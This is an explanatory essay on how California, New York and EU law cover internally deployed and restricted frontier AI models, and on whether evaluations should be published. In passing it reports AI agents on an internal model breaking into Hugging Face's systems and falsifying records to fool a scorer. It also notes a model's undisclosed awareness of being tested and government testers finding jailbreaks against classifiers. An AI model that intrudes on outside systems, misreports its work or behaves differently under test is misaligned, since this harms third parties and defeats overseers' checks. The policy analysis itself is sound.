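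#### Incidents and staff complaints

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, even if it involves a model used only by staff. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
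- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

These definitions are narrow. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first item until someone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or damage near $1 billion, so it would have to qualify under the last item. Some agents falsified their records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion would probably not apply, because OpenAI's test had a different purpose, but it is debatable whether the falsified records demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

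SB 53 gives officials another source of information about internal models by protecting employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, that they have reasonable cause to believe exists. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. Employees' reports to officials may be more useful than the summaries, because an employee can describe a problem that management has left out.

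### What New York changes

Pozza, Scott and White (2026) write in *The RAISE Act* that New York borrowed its language on transparency reports from California and uses the same definition of deployment. The two states' laws differ mostly in what officials can do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

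A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and employee complaints, but does not list the summaries. New York's office can also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could define internal use without new legislation.

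Under New York's RAISE Act, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. New York has no equivalent of California's employee protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act also dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits.

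The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads this as covering developers that make their models available there. That reading would treat internal models differently from the act's wording. Under the wording, an internal model that staff use in New York is "operating" in the state, even if its developer sells nothing there. But because the wording applies to each model separately, a model built and used entirely in California might not be covered, even if its developer sells other products in New York.

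The confidentiality rule also appears to contain a drafting mistake. Section 1422 requires internal-use summaries to be sent to the office, but the exemption from public-records requests refers to reports made under section 1421. Read literally, the exemption does not cover the summaries while they are in the office's own files, though they become exempt if the office sends them to another government body. A court might well treat the reference to section 1421 as a mistake, since the act elsewhere requires the office to protect these reports from unauthorised access.

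Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, so the requirement covers internal use. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

### The European Union's market test

A developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market when it first supplies the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count access through an online interface as supply, even if the developer keeps the weights. Although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

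The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the number of operations before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone uses it, whereas SB 53 requires no notice of a new training run.

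The public learns much less than officials do. The act requires developers to publish a summary of the training content, but they must give technical documentation, including evaluation results, to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a fuller Model Report. They need to publish only a summary of this report, without sensitive details, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. European officials can therefore learn how a company uses a model internally if that model is also on the market.

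The guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A security variant such as GPT-5.6-Cyber and a helpful-only snapshot therefore both count as the same model as their public parent. The developer must keep the model's documents and risk assessment up to date to cover these versions, but does not need a separate set for each. By the same logic, a version that never leaves the company is covered if it comes from the same pretraining run as a model on the EU market. Many internal versions therefore fall under the rules without anyone having to settle whether internal deployment itself is covered.

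#### A new model that only staff use

It is hard to say whether the AI Act covers a model from a new pretraining run that the developer offers to nobody outside the company. A summary by Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, gives an argument that it does not. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the market or put AI *systems* into service, but it does not mention putting *models* into service, so a model that never reaches the market would seem to fall outside it.

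Pistillo argues that the EU's AI Act would cover most useful internal models once staff in the EU began to work with them. Staff rarely use a model's weights alone; they use a system that combines the weights with tools and permissions. Under the act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". According to recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles, a developer that builds its own model into a system put into service has placed the model on the market.

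The argument is persuasive for a company with European staff, but it relies heavily on a recital. Recitals can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo notes about a different recital. The argument is also weaker for a model that runs in California and has only American users. Pistillo suggests that the act could still apply if staff in the EU received the model's output, but a company could avoid this by keeping the output out of the EU.

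Recital 97 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act also exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the copy of the recital published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

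The Commission has not been entirely consistent about how these two sentences fit together. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception to models without systemic risk, so the law would cover practically every frontier model that staff use in the EU. The 2025 guidelines give only one example of internal use that counts as placing a model on the market: use in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's next public product probably fits that example. A model that staff use only to prove theorems might not, although the 2024 document would still cover it.

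#### The exceptions for research

The AI Act exempts models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Developers could argue that this covers models that automate AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because a recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

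He draws the boundary by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, as scientific, and scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By this analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods would not.

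Pistillo acknowledges that size is an uncertain guide, since some pure science projects are enormous, such as CERN's particle collider. The purpose of research can also change, because a discovery made out of curiosity may shape the next commercial model. But the word "sole" makes it difficult to exempt a general-purpose assistant that staff use for both research and product work.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. It would protect early experiments, but Pistillo reads it as ending when internal deployment begins. He adds that it does not remove the duties for models the act already covers. Under the code of practice, signatories assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and continue to develop or use it only if they find those risks acceptable.

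### Three cases under the three laws

The table assumes a large developer and a model above the computing thresholds.

| Case | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted variant sold to 100 approved firms | Public report at launch if the variant is new or substantially modified. **Unclear** if only the classifiers differ | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Covered if any of the firms is in the EU, or if the public parent is on sale there. The developer updates the parent's documents |
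| A helpful-only snapshot lent to an evaluator | No public report if evaluation is the main purpose | The same | Part of the parent model's risk assessment. **Unclear** if the parent never reaches the market |
| A model used only by staff | No public report; confidential summary of any assessment. **Unclear** whether training and testing are "use" | The same. **Unclear** if the model stays outside New York | **Disputed**: Pistillo would cover most such models used in the EU; the opposing reading requires a place on the market |

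The American laws don't require a public report on the snapshot because their definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exclusion is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to publish a report each time they arranged a test. But the evaluator's work may not count as the developer's internal use either, and then the quarterly summary would not have to cover it. The developer must still report any critical incident and, if it later deploys the model, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

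The words "primary purpose" could also cause disputes. Someone who measures whether a snapshot can design a virus is clearly evaluating it. A researcher who uses the snapshot to attack a different model is using it as a tool, and a customer in an early pilot may be doing both. A developer that called a commercial pilot an evaluation would be reading the exception too broadly, particularly if the customer was paying for useful work.

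By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It is not required to review the meaning of "deploy" or "internal use", on which the second and third cases depend.

Illinois' SB 315 also requires annual audits from 2028. In all three cases, this should mean that someone other than the developer checks the developer's compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. An audit would be most useful for the staff-only model, because no customer or outside evaluator has seen it.

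The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could bring an auditor in sooner. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force of its own and doesn't change the reporting triggers in the table. But if a large developer promises an audit in its published safety framework, California can fine it under SB 53 for breaking that promise.

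## Whether the evaluations should be published

METR wants developers to be more open about unreleased models, but accepts that transparency sometimes weakens security. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its restricted models and still redacts its Risk Reports. The disagreement is mostly about which results to publish, how soon, and who should see the rest.

### Arguments for publication

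#### Risks to people who cannot use the model

METR argued that even an unreleased model puts outsiders at risk, and that people deserve to know how a company handles a risk it imposes on them. It concluded that developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent experts examine them, even for models the public cannot use.

The first premise now has much better support. Agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer for that model. Anthropic has warned that a determined state might gain access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

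METR also argued that people can prepare if they know what a model can do. Its example was an image model without safeguards that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. Someone who knows such a model exists has reason to distrust a shocking photograph.

One objection to publishing is that most people can't use the results. A reader who learns that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working Firefox exploits can at least keep the browser up to date, but few readers could act on a virology score. This weakens the case for publishing detailed scores more than the case for publishing dangers and precautions, and METR asked mainly for the latter. It wanted developers to publish their policies on when to build more capable models, how to disclose dangerous abilities and how to limit the risks of internal use. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, to give the public some assurance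 that companies follow these policies.

#### Evidence for decisions about access

Whether a developer should restrict a model depends on how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders cannot judge the decision without evidence on both points, so Bowen and colleagues conclude that developers should report it. They cite an older example in which Meta published one sentence about its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, reporting that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

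The US government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows the weakness of giving the evidence only to officials. In *Fable is Back*, Alberto quotes Anthropic's later explanation that the jailbreak behind the order came from Amazon researchers, who had used it to identify several software flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the behaviour the researchers had reported.

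Customers lost a model for more than two weeks because of evidence they could not examine. Officials had taken part in the decision about access, so they were poorly placed to be the only judges of that decision. But to assess the order, customers needed only a description of how severe the flaws were and a comparison with other models, not Amazon's method.

#### A preview of public models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later. If a restricted model's abilities can appear in a public model that quickly, software maintainers or lawmakers who take longer than that to prepare need the evaluation results while the model is still restricted. METR's point about preparation supports this conclusion.

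However, the public model may behave quite differently. Fable 5's classifiers kept its hacking performance close to that of Opus 4.8, so the Mythos Preview results would have greatly overstated what a Fable user could do. Some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, also never reach the public.

This reply is correct about the developer's next product, but defenders also have to prepare for thieves and for other companies' models, which Anthropic expected to catch up within a year. Results from a restricted model help predict that threat because they show what a model can do when nothing blocks it.

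#### Outside scrutiny and Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosure improves safety because developers overlook some of their own mistakes and outsiders can find them if they have the information. A paragraph in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an unusually clear test of this argument.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with a 319-page card. On page 13, Anthropic described a safeguard that it had left out of the launch announcement. Fable would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to pretrain a large model or designing AI chips, and Anthropic would not tell users when this happened. The company worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards.

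*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. The paragraph listed three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, using "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. The last two would have changed how the model worked, so safety findings from Mythos 5 might not have applied to the weakened answers. The first version of the card also had a footnote about the alignment of models that had this safeguard. Anthropic removed the footnote when it changed the safeguard.

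Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible, but suppose that all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations and that these sent an average amount of traffic:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

The effect on a few AI research groups could have been large even though almost nobody else would have noticed. If those groups sent an average number of requests, nearly a third of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been 3%.

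Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a further concern that academic researchers might be unable to test the model properly. A researcher who tested Fable's skill at AI development would have measured a deliberately weakened model.

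On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 and the user would see a notice each time, as with cybersecurity and biology. On 11 June Anthropic revised the card and listed the changes at the front.

Criticism almost certainly caused the reversal. Anthropic defended the hidden safeguard in the card on Tuesday and apologised for it on Wednesday, and no new technical finding appeared in between. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so Anthropic would have needed more time to make one robust, while a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to a visible safeguard even though it expected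 more false alarms. That would be odd if it had already planned to switch for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) also names the backlash as the cause.

Researchers probably would not have learned of the safeguard if the card had not disclosed it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says that researchers noticed the weaker answers themselves and that the documentation did not mention the restriction, but the wording Willison quotes shows that it did. The safeguard would also have been hard to detect, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. If the safeguard lowered success on some task from 70% to 50%, a tester would need about 90 attempts with it and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, and the public had no version without it.

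Anthropic's correction made the restriction visible but kept it in place, and Willison would have preferred the company to drop it entirely. Visibility also made the safeguard easier to probe, so users got more honesty but also more false alarms. The hidden safeguard attracted attention because it affected a popular public product, and a similar passage about a model with 100 approved customers might have gone unnoticed.

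One reply to the general argument is that private scrutiny can correct mistakes too. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards without anyone having to publish the attacks first. But such testers look for technical weaknesses, and the objection to Fable's hidden safeguard was that it was unfair to users, even if it worked exactly as Anthropic intended. Users were the most likely to notice that unfairness.

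### Arguments against publication

#### Help for attackers

Some evaluation results would show an attacker which model is worth stealing or how to get past its safeguards. If attackers could use that information before the developer fixed the weakness, publishing it would do more harm than good. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about details of monitoring and stress tests.

Anthropic's explanation of the hidden safeguard supports the premise that information helps people evade safeguards. But the argument applies much more to the prompts that made a model comply than to a finding that the model is dangerous, from which an attacker learns little. METR sees slight protection in keeping a model's existence secret, but that protection ends once the developer invites customers to apply, so it matters mainly for internal-only models.

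#### Tests that end up in training data

If someone publishes a test's questions and answers online, a later model may memorise some of them in training, and its score will no longer measure what it can do with new questions. For example, a model that could solve 60% of new questions but had memorised 20% of the test would score:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%

A model that has memorised a published test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution. Memorising a test of refusals can make a model look safer than it is, because it may refuse the published requests and comply with new ones. A model may also learn to recognise a published test and behave better during it. Anthropic already found that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being tested, which it did not always mention in its reasoning.

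These are good reasons to keep test questions private, but a developer can publish a score without publishing the questions. It can describe the kind of task, give a few retired examples and keep the rest private. Anthropic's virus-shell test relied on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, and Anthropic could still report how the models ranked. Other researchers cannot repeat a test exactly without all the questions, so an outside evaluator should hold a copy.

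#### Cost and trade secrets

The commercial objection is that writing reports takes staff away from other safety work and that the reports may reveal a company's plans to competitors. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a report that mentions a new family of models well before release, from which competitors would learn that a new pretraining run had taken place. They also concede that some of the research tests they want companies to report are difficult and expensive to run reliably.

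They reply that companies could give information about model families to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. A company could also prepare its public report by redacting the quarterly summaries it must already send to officials. Both suggestions would make reporting on internal models less burdensome.

For a restricted model sold to customers, most of the cost is for testing that the developer needs to do anyway. Writing a very long card adds to that cost and may not inform more people. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard, but people who read only the much shorter launch announcement would not have known about it. A two-page summary of new restrictions and changed risk judgements would cost little and be more useful to most readers than 50 more pages of benchmark results.

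#### Claims outsiders cannot check

One argument against publishing the evaluations is that a report nobody can check may be worse than none. If outsiders cannot use a model, they cannot repeat the developer's tests. Readers may then treat a polished report as proof of safety, even though a company that had found serious problems could publish one that looked much the same.

On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) bases a version of this complaint on the model's name. It contrasts *logos*, a claim people can question, with *mythos*, a story they accept without verifying, and argues that the name encourages the public to take Anthropic's account on trust. The essay overstates its case, because Anthropic had published more than 240 pages of evaluations of Mythos Preview two months earlier. Readers could question Anthropic's reasoning in those pages, but they could not rerun its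 tests.

How much an unchecked report should reassure anyone depends on how often an unsafe company would publish the same thing. Suppose that 80% of companies have adequate safeguards, that 95% of these publish a reassuring report, and that 60% of the others do so too. The chance that a company with a reassuring report really has adequate safeguards is:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86%

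In this invented example, a reassuring report raises a reader's confidence that the company is safe only from 80% to 86%. If outside checks reduced the share of unsafe companies with a reassuring report from 60% to 15%, confidence would rise to 96%. This suggests that the best response to unverifiable reports is to add outside checks, since withholding the reports would leave readers with even less information.

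A published report also lets people hold the company to what it said, and it can expose honest errors. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, which had called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" while the body of the card called it "very low". It is unclear whether an outside reader had pointed out the discrepancy, but anyone comparing the two passages could have noticed it.

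#### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known criticism of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview in an April 2026 interview on the podcast *Core Memory*. He called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it, and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. He suggested that fear was an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. This account comes from HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays a Business Insider report of the interview.

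Applied to evaluations, the argument is that published results may serve as advertising, because a company profits when its model looks uniquely powerful and frightening test results make it look that way. Both premises are plausible. A score showing that a model writes far more exploits than its predecessor is both a safety warning and a strong reason for a security team to buy the model.

Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* replies that the whole industry, including Altman, has used such rhetoric for years. He has signed public statements about the risk of human extinction and told the US Congress that AI should be regulated. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to approved users that April. In the same interview, Altman acknowledged that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently, though OpenAI would lean towards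 wider access.

This shows that Altman was inconsistent, but not that he was wrong about Anthropic. The better reply is that Anthropic's claims could be true even if it had a commercial motive for publishing them, and other people's results supported them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own browser.

The charge is harder to dismiss when a restriction also hurts competitors. After the Fable 5 episode, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype meant "to justify monopolistic behavior". Anthropic gave a safety reason for the safeguard, which would also have slowed rival developers. More published evidence about the danger would help readers weigh the two motives. Readers have good reason to suspect advertising if a developer reports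 only alarming abilities and leaves out failed tests, comparisons with public models and the limits of its evidence.

#### An incentive not to look

Charnock and colleagues attribute to METR the concern that a duty to publish may discourage companies from looking for problems. The argument holds only if companies have some choice about which tests to run and bad results harm them more in public than in private.

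Suppose an optional test costs $0.5 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing a problem. Finding the problem early would save the company $5 million, but publishing it would cost $10 million in lost business. In millions of dollars, the expected value of the test is:

- if the result stays private: 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 = +0.5
- if the company must publish: 0.2 × (5 − 10) − 0.5 = −1.5

A company concerned only with money would skip an otherwise worthwhile test if it had to publish the results. Companies could also learn from the reaction to the hidden safeguard to disclose less, since a company that had said nothing would probably have escaped the criticism.

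The usual reply is to specify the tests in advance. If every developer had to report its model's dangerous abilities, its refusals and how well its safeguards resist attack, as Bowen and colleagues recommend, a missing result would be obvious. But Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may treat any such standard as the most they need to do. A sensible rule would therefore require developers to publish the results of a core set of tests and let them report exploratory work confidentially, unless a result changes the overall risk judgement.

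### Between publishing and withholding

Redaction, which Charnock and colleagues favour, is the simplest compromise. The developer publishes the report but removes details that could help an attacker or competitor. But readers cannot tell whether the developer removed a security detail or an embarrassing result. California's requirement to explain redactions helps, though the developer still decides what to remove. Redaction would be more trustworthy if an outside evaluator read the full report and confirmed that the public version gave a fair account of it.

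Delaying publication makes sense for information that will become less dangerous, such as a weakness in a classifier that the developer is about to replace, but not for information that people need before making a decision. A card published three months after a restricted model's launch would come too late to help a customer decide at launch whether to connect the model to its systems. A delay also needs an end date or a clear condition for publication. OpenAI's promise of a card for GPT-5.6-Cyber had neither, so readers could not tell when the card was overdue.

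A third possibility is to give the details to governments. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers publish at least whether a model has crossed each capability threshold, and give their full methods and results to government safety institutes. The institutes would write public summaries, which developers would include in their cards. Officials would also test versions of the model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues compare this with Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities evaluate a model themselves, using its source code if necessary.

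The proposal would keep dangerous details away from attackers and let someone other than the company write the summary. But the minimum it sets for the public is too low. "The model did not cross the threshold" is only slightly more informative than the sentence about Llama 3.1 that Bowen and colleagues criticise. The public version should also name the model version tested, describe the safeguards that were on, and identify who checked the result. Foreign readers must also trust a government that does not answer to them and may have a strategic interest in its own companies.

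In outside attestation, an independent body sees the confidential evidence and publishes its own conclusion. METR did something close to this for Mythos 5. Its testing supported Anthropic's judgement that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and Anthropic reported this in the card. An attestation is more convincing when the evaluator publishes it separately, chooses some of the tests and can disclose that a company refused access. Readers of METR's assessment of four companies' internal models could not tell whether a fifth company had withdrawn.

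Attestation reveals less than publishing the full evidence, but it is the only one of these compromises that directly addresses verification. It also works well with the others, because an evaluator can confirm that redactions were fair, that a delay is still necessary, or that a summary matches the confidential results.

### How software flaws are disclosed

Security researchers faced a similar choice long before developers restricted AI models. Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found warns users but gives attackers a method before a repair exists, while keeping it secret leaves users exposed if an attacker finds it independently. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before one or both of them publish the details. METR made this comparison in its essay, noting that responsible disclosure of a newly found flaw does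 not require announcing it at once, and that the same can apply to a model's abilities.

The comparison with coordinated disclosure works best for jailbreaks, because someone finds the jailbreak, the developer can respond, and there is often a repair, such as a new classifier. The Amazon report on Fable 5 is an example, but the result was much more disruptive than usual. It led to a government order, a worldwide suspension and a public argument about how serious the finding was, rather than a quiet repair followed by publication. Anthropic afterwards called for the industry to adopt a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks. An agreed severity scale would have been especially useful, because the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model should be recalled over a method that exposed flaws other models could also find.

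The comparison with software flaws is weaker for a model's abilities. The details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. A developer cannot fix a model's ability to write exploits this way, because that ability also makes the model useful to defenders. The developer can only add safeguards or limit who uses the model, and anyone who steals the weights gets the ability intact. Waiting for a fix before publishing could therefore mean never publishing. A better time to publish details of an ability is when widely available models have caught up, because secrecy then protects very little.

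Software flaw disclosure and AI evaluation also differ in who controls the timing. An outside researcher who finds a software flaw can press the maker to repair it by threatening to publish if the maker does nothing. An AI developer that evaluates its own model may be the only one that knows the result, so nobody else can impose a deadline. To impose one, a regulator or outside evaluator would have to see the result early and have the right to publish a summary if the developer missed an agreed date.

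### Sorting five findings

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a cybersecurity variant of its public model and will release it to approved customers next week. Tests have produced five findings. The last is the set of elicitation prompts, the instructions testers used to draw out the variant's best performance.

| Finding | Benefit of publishing | Harm of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
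| Threshold verdict: "High" but not "Critical" | High | Low | Publish at launch |
| Benchmark score: 62% on an exploit-writing test, against 35% for the public model without its filters | High | Low | Publish at launch, but keep the test questions private |
| Refusal rate: 4% of advanced hacking requests, against 97% for the public model | Medium | Low overall, higher if broken down by topic | Publish the overall rate and delay the breakdown |
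| 40 unpatched flaws in a widely used server program | Low until a repair exists | Very high | Tell the maintainers now and delay the details |
| Elicitation prompts | Medium | High and lasting | Withhold from the public, but share with trusted evaluators |

The verdict on whether the variant crossed a threshold explains why the developer restricted it and which safeguards it needs. Attackers could infer almost all of this from the restriction itself. The developer should also publish a short account of the evidence and of any outside check, since the verdict is hard to assess on its own.

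The benchmark score shows how much the variant adds to the public model. Publishing it might persuade a thief that the variant is worth stealing, but a product advertised to security teams is already an obvious target. The developer should also state how many attempts each model had, because a 27-point gap would mean little if the variant had ten attempts and the public model had one.

An overall refusal rate of 4% shows customers and regulators that the variant itself will stop very little misuse, so safety depends on vetting and monitoring. Publishing refusal rates by topic is riskier, especially for the public model. If that model refused 99% of requests about stealing passwords but only 80% of requests about disabling security software, the published rates would show an attacker where to start. The developer should strengthen the weak area first and then publish both the old and new figures.

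The developer should report the 40 flaws to the program's maintainers immediately. At launch, it can publish the number of flaws without naming the program, which gives readers some evidence of the variant's ability. If the maintainers repair 30 of the flaws within 60 days and most users install the repairs by day 90, the developer can then publish the details of those 30. A strict deadline for publishing the other ten could do harm, because AI models now find flaws faster than many maintainers can repair them, and a small volunteer team may be working as fast as it can. The developer can reasonably extend the deadline while work continues. If the maintainers have abandoned the program, users need a warning and advice on how to protect themselves, even though the warning will also alert attackers.

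Publishing the elicitation prompts would help other researchers repeat the test and check whether the developer had tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities. But the prompts might also work on the public model or a competitor's, and no single fix would make them harmless on every model. A government institute or another evaluator should receive the exact prompts. The public can have a general description that includes the tools, the number of attempts and the computing power used, so that other experts could judge roughly how thorough the test was.

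The developer also has to consider whether findings that seem safe to publish separately would reveal the location of unpatched flaws when published together. For example, the developer might report that the variant found 40 flaws in an unnamed server program, and also publish a table of benchmark results for each program tested. If the table includes only one server program, readers can guess that it contains the flaws. The developer should therefore withhold that row until the maintainers have repaired the flaws.
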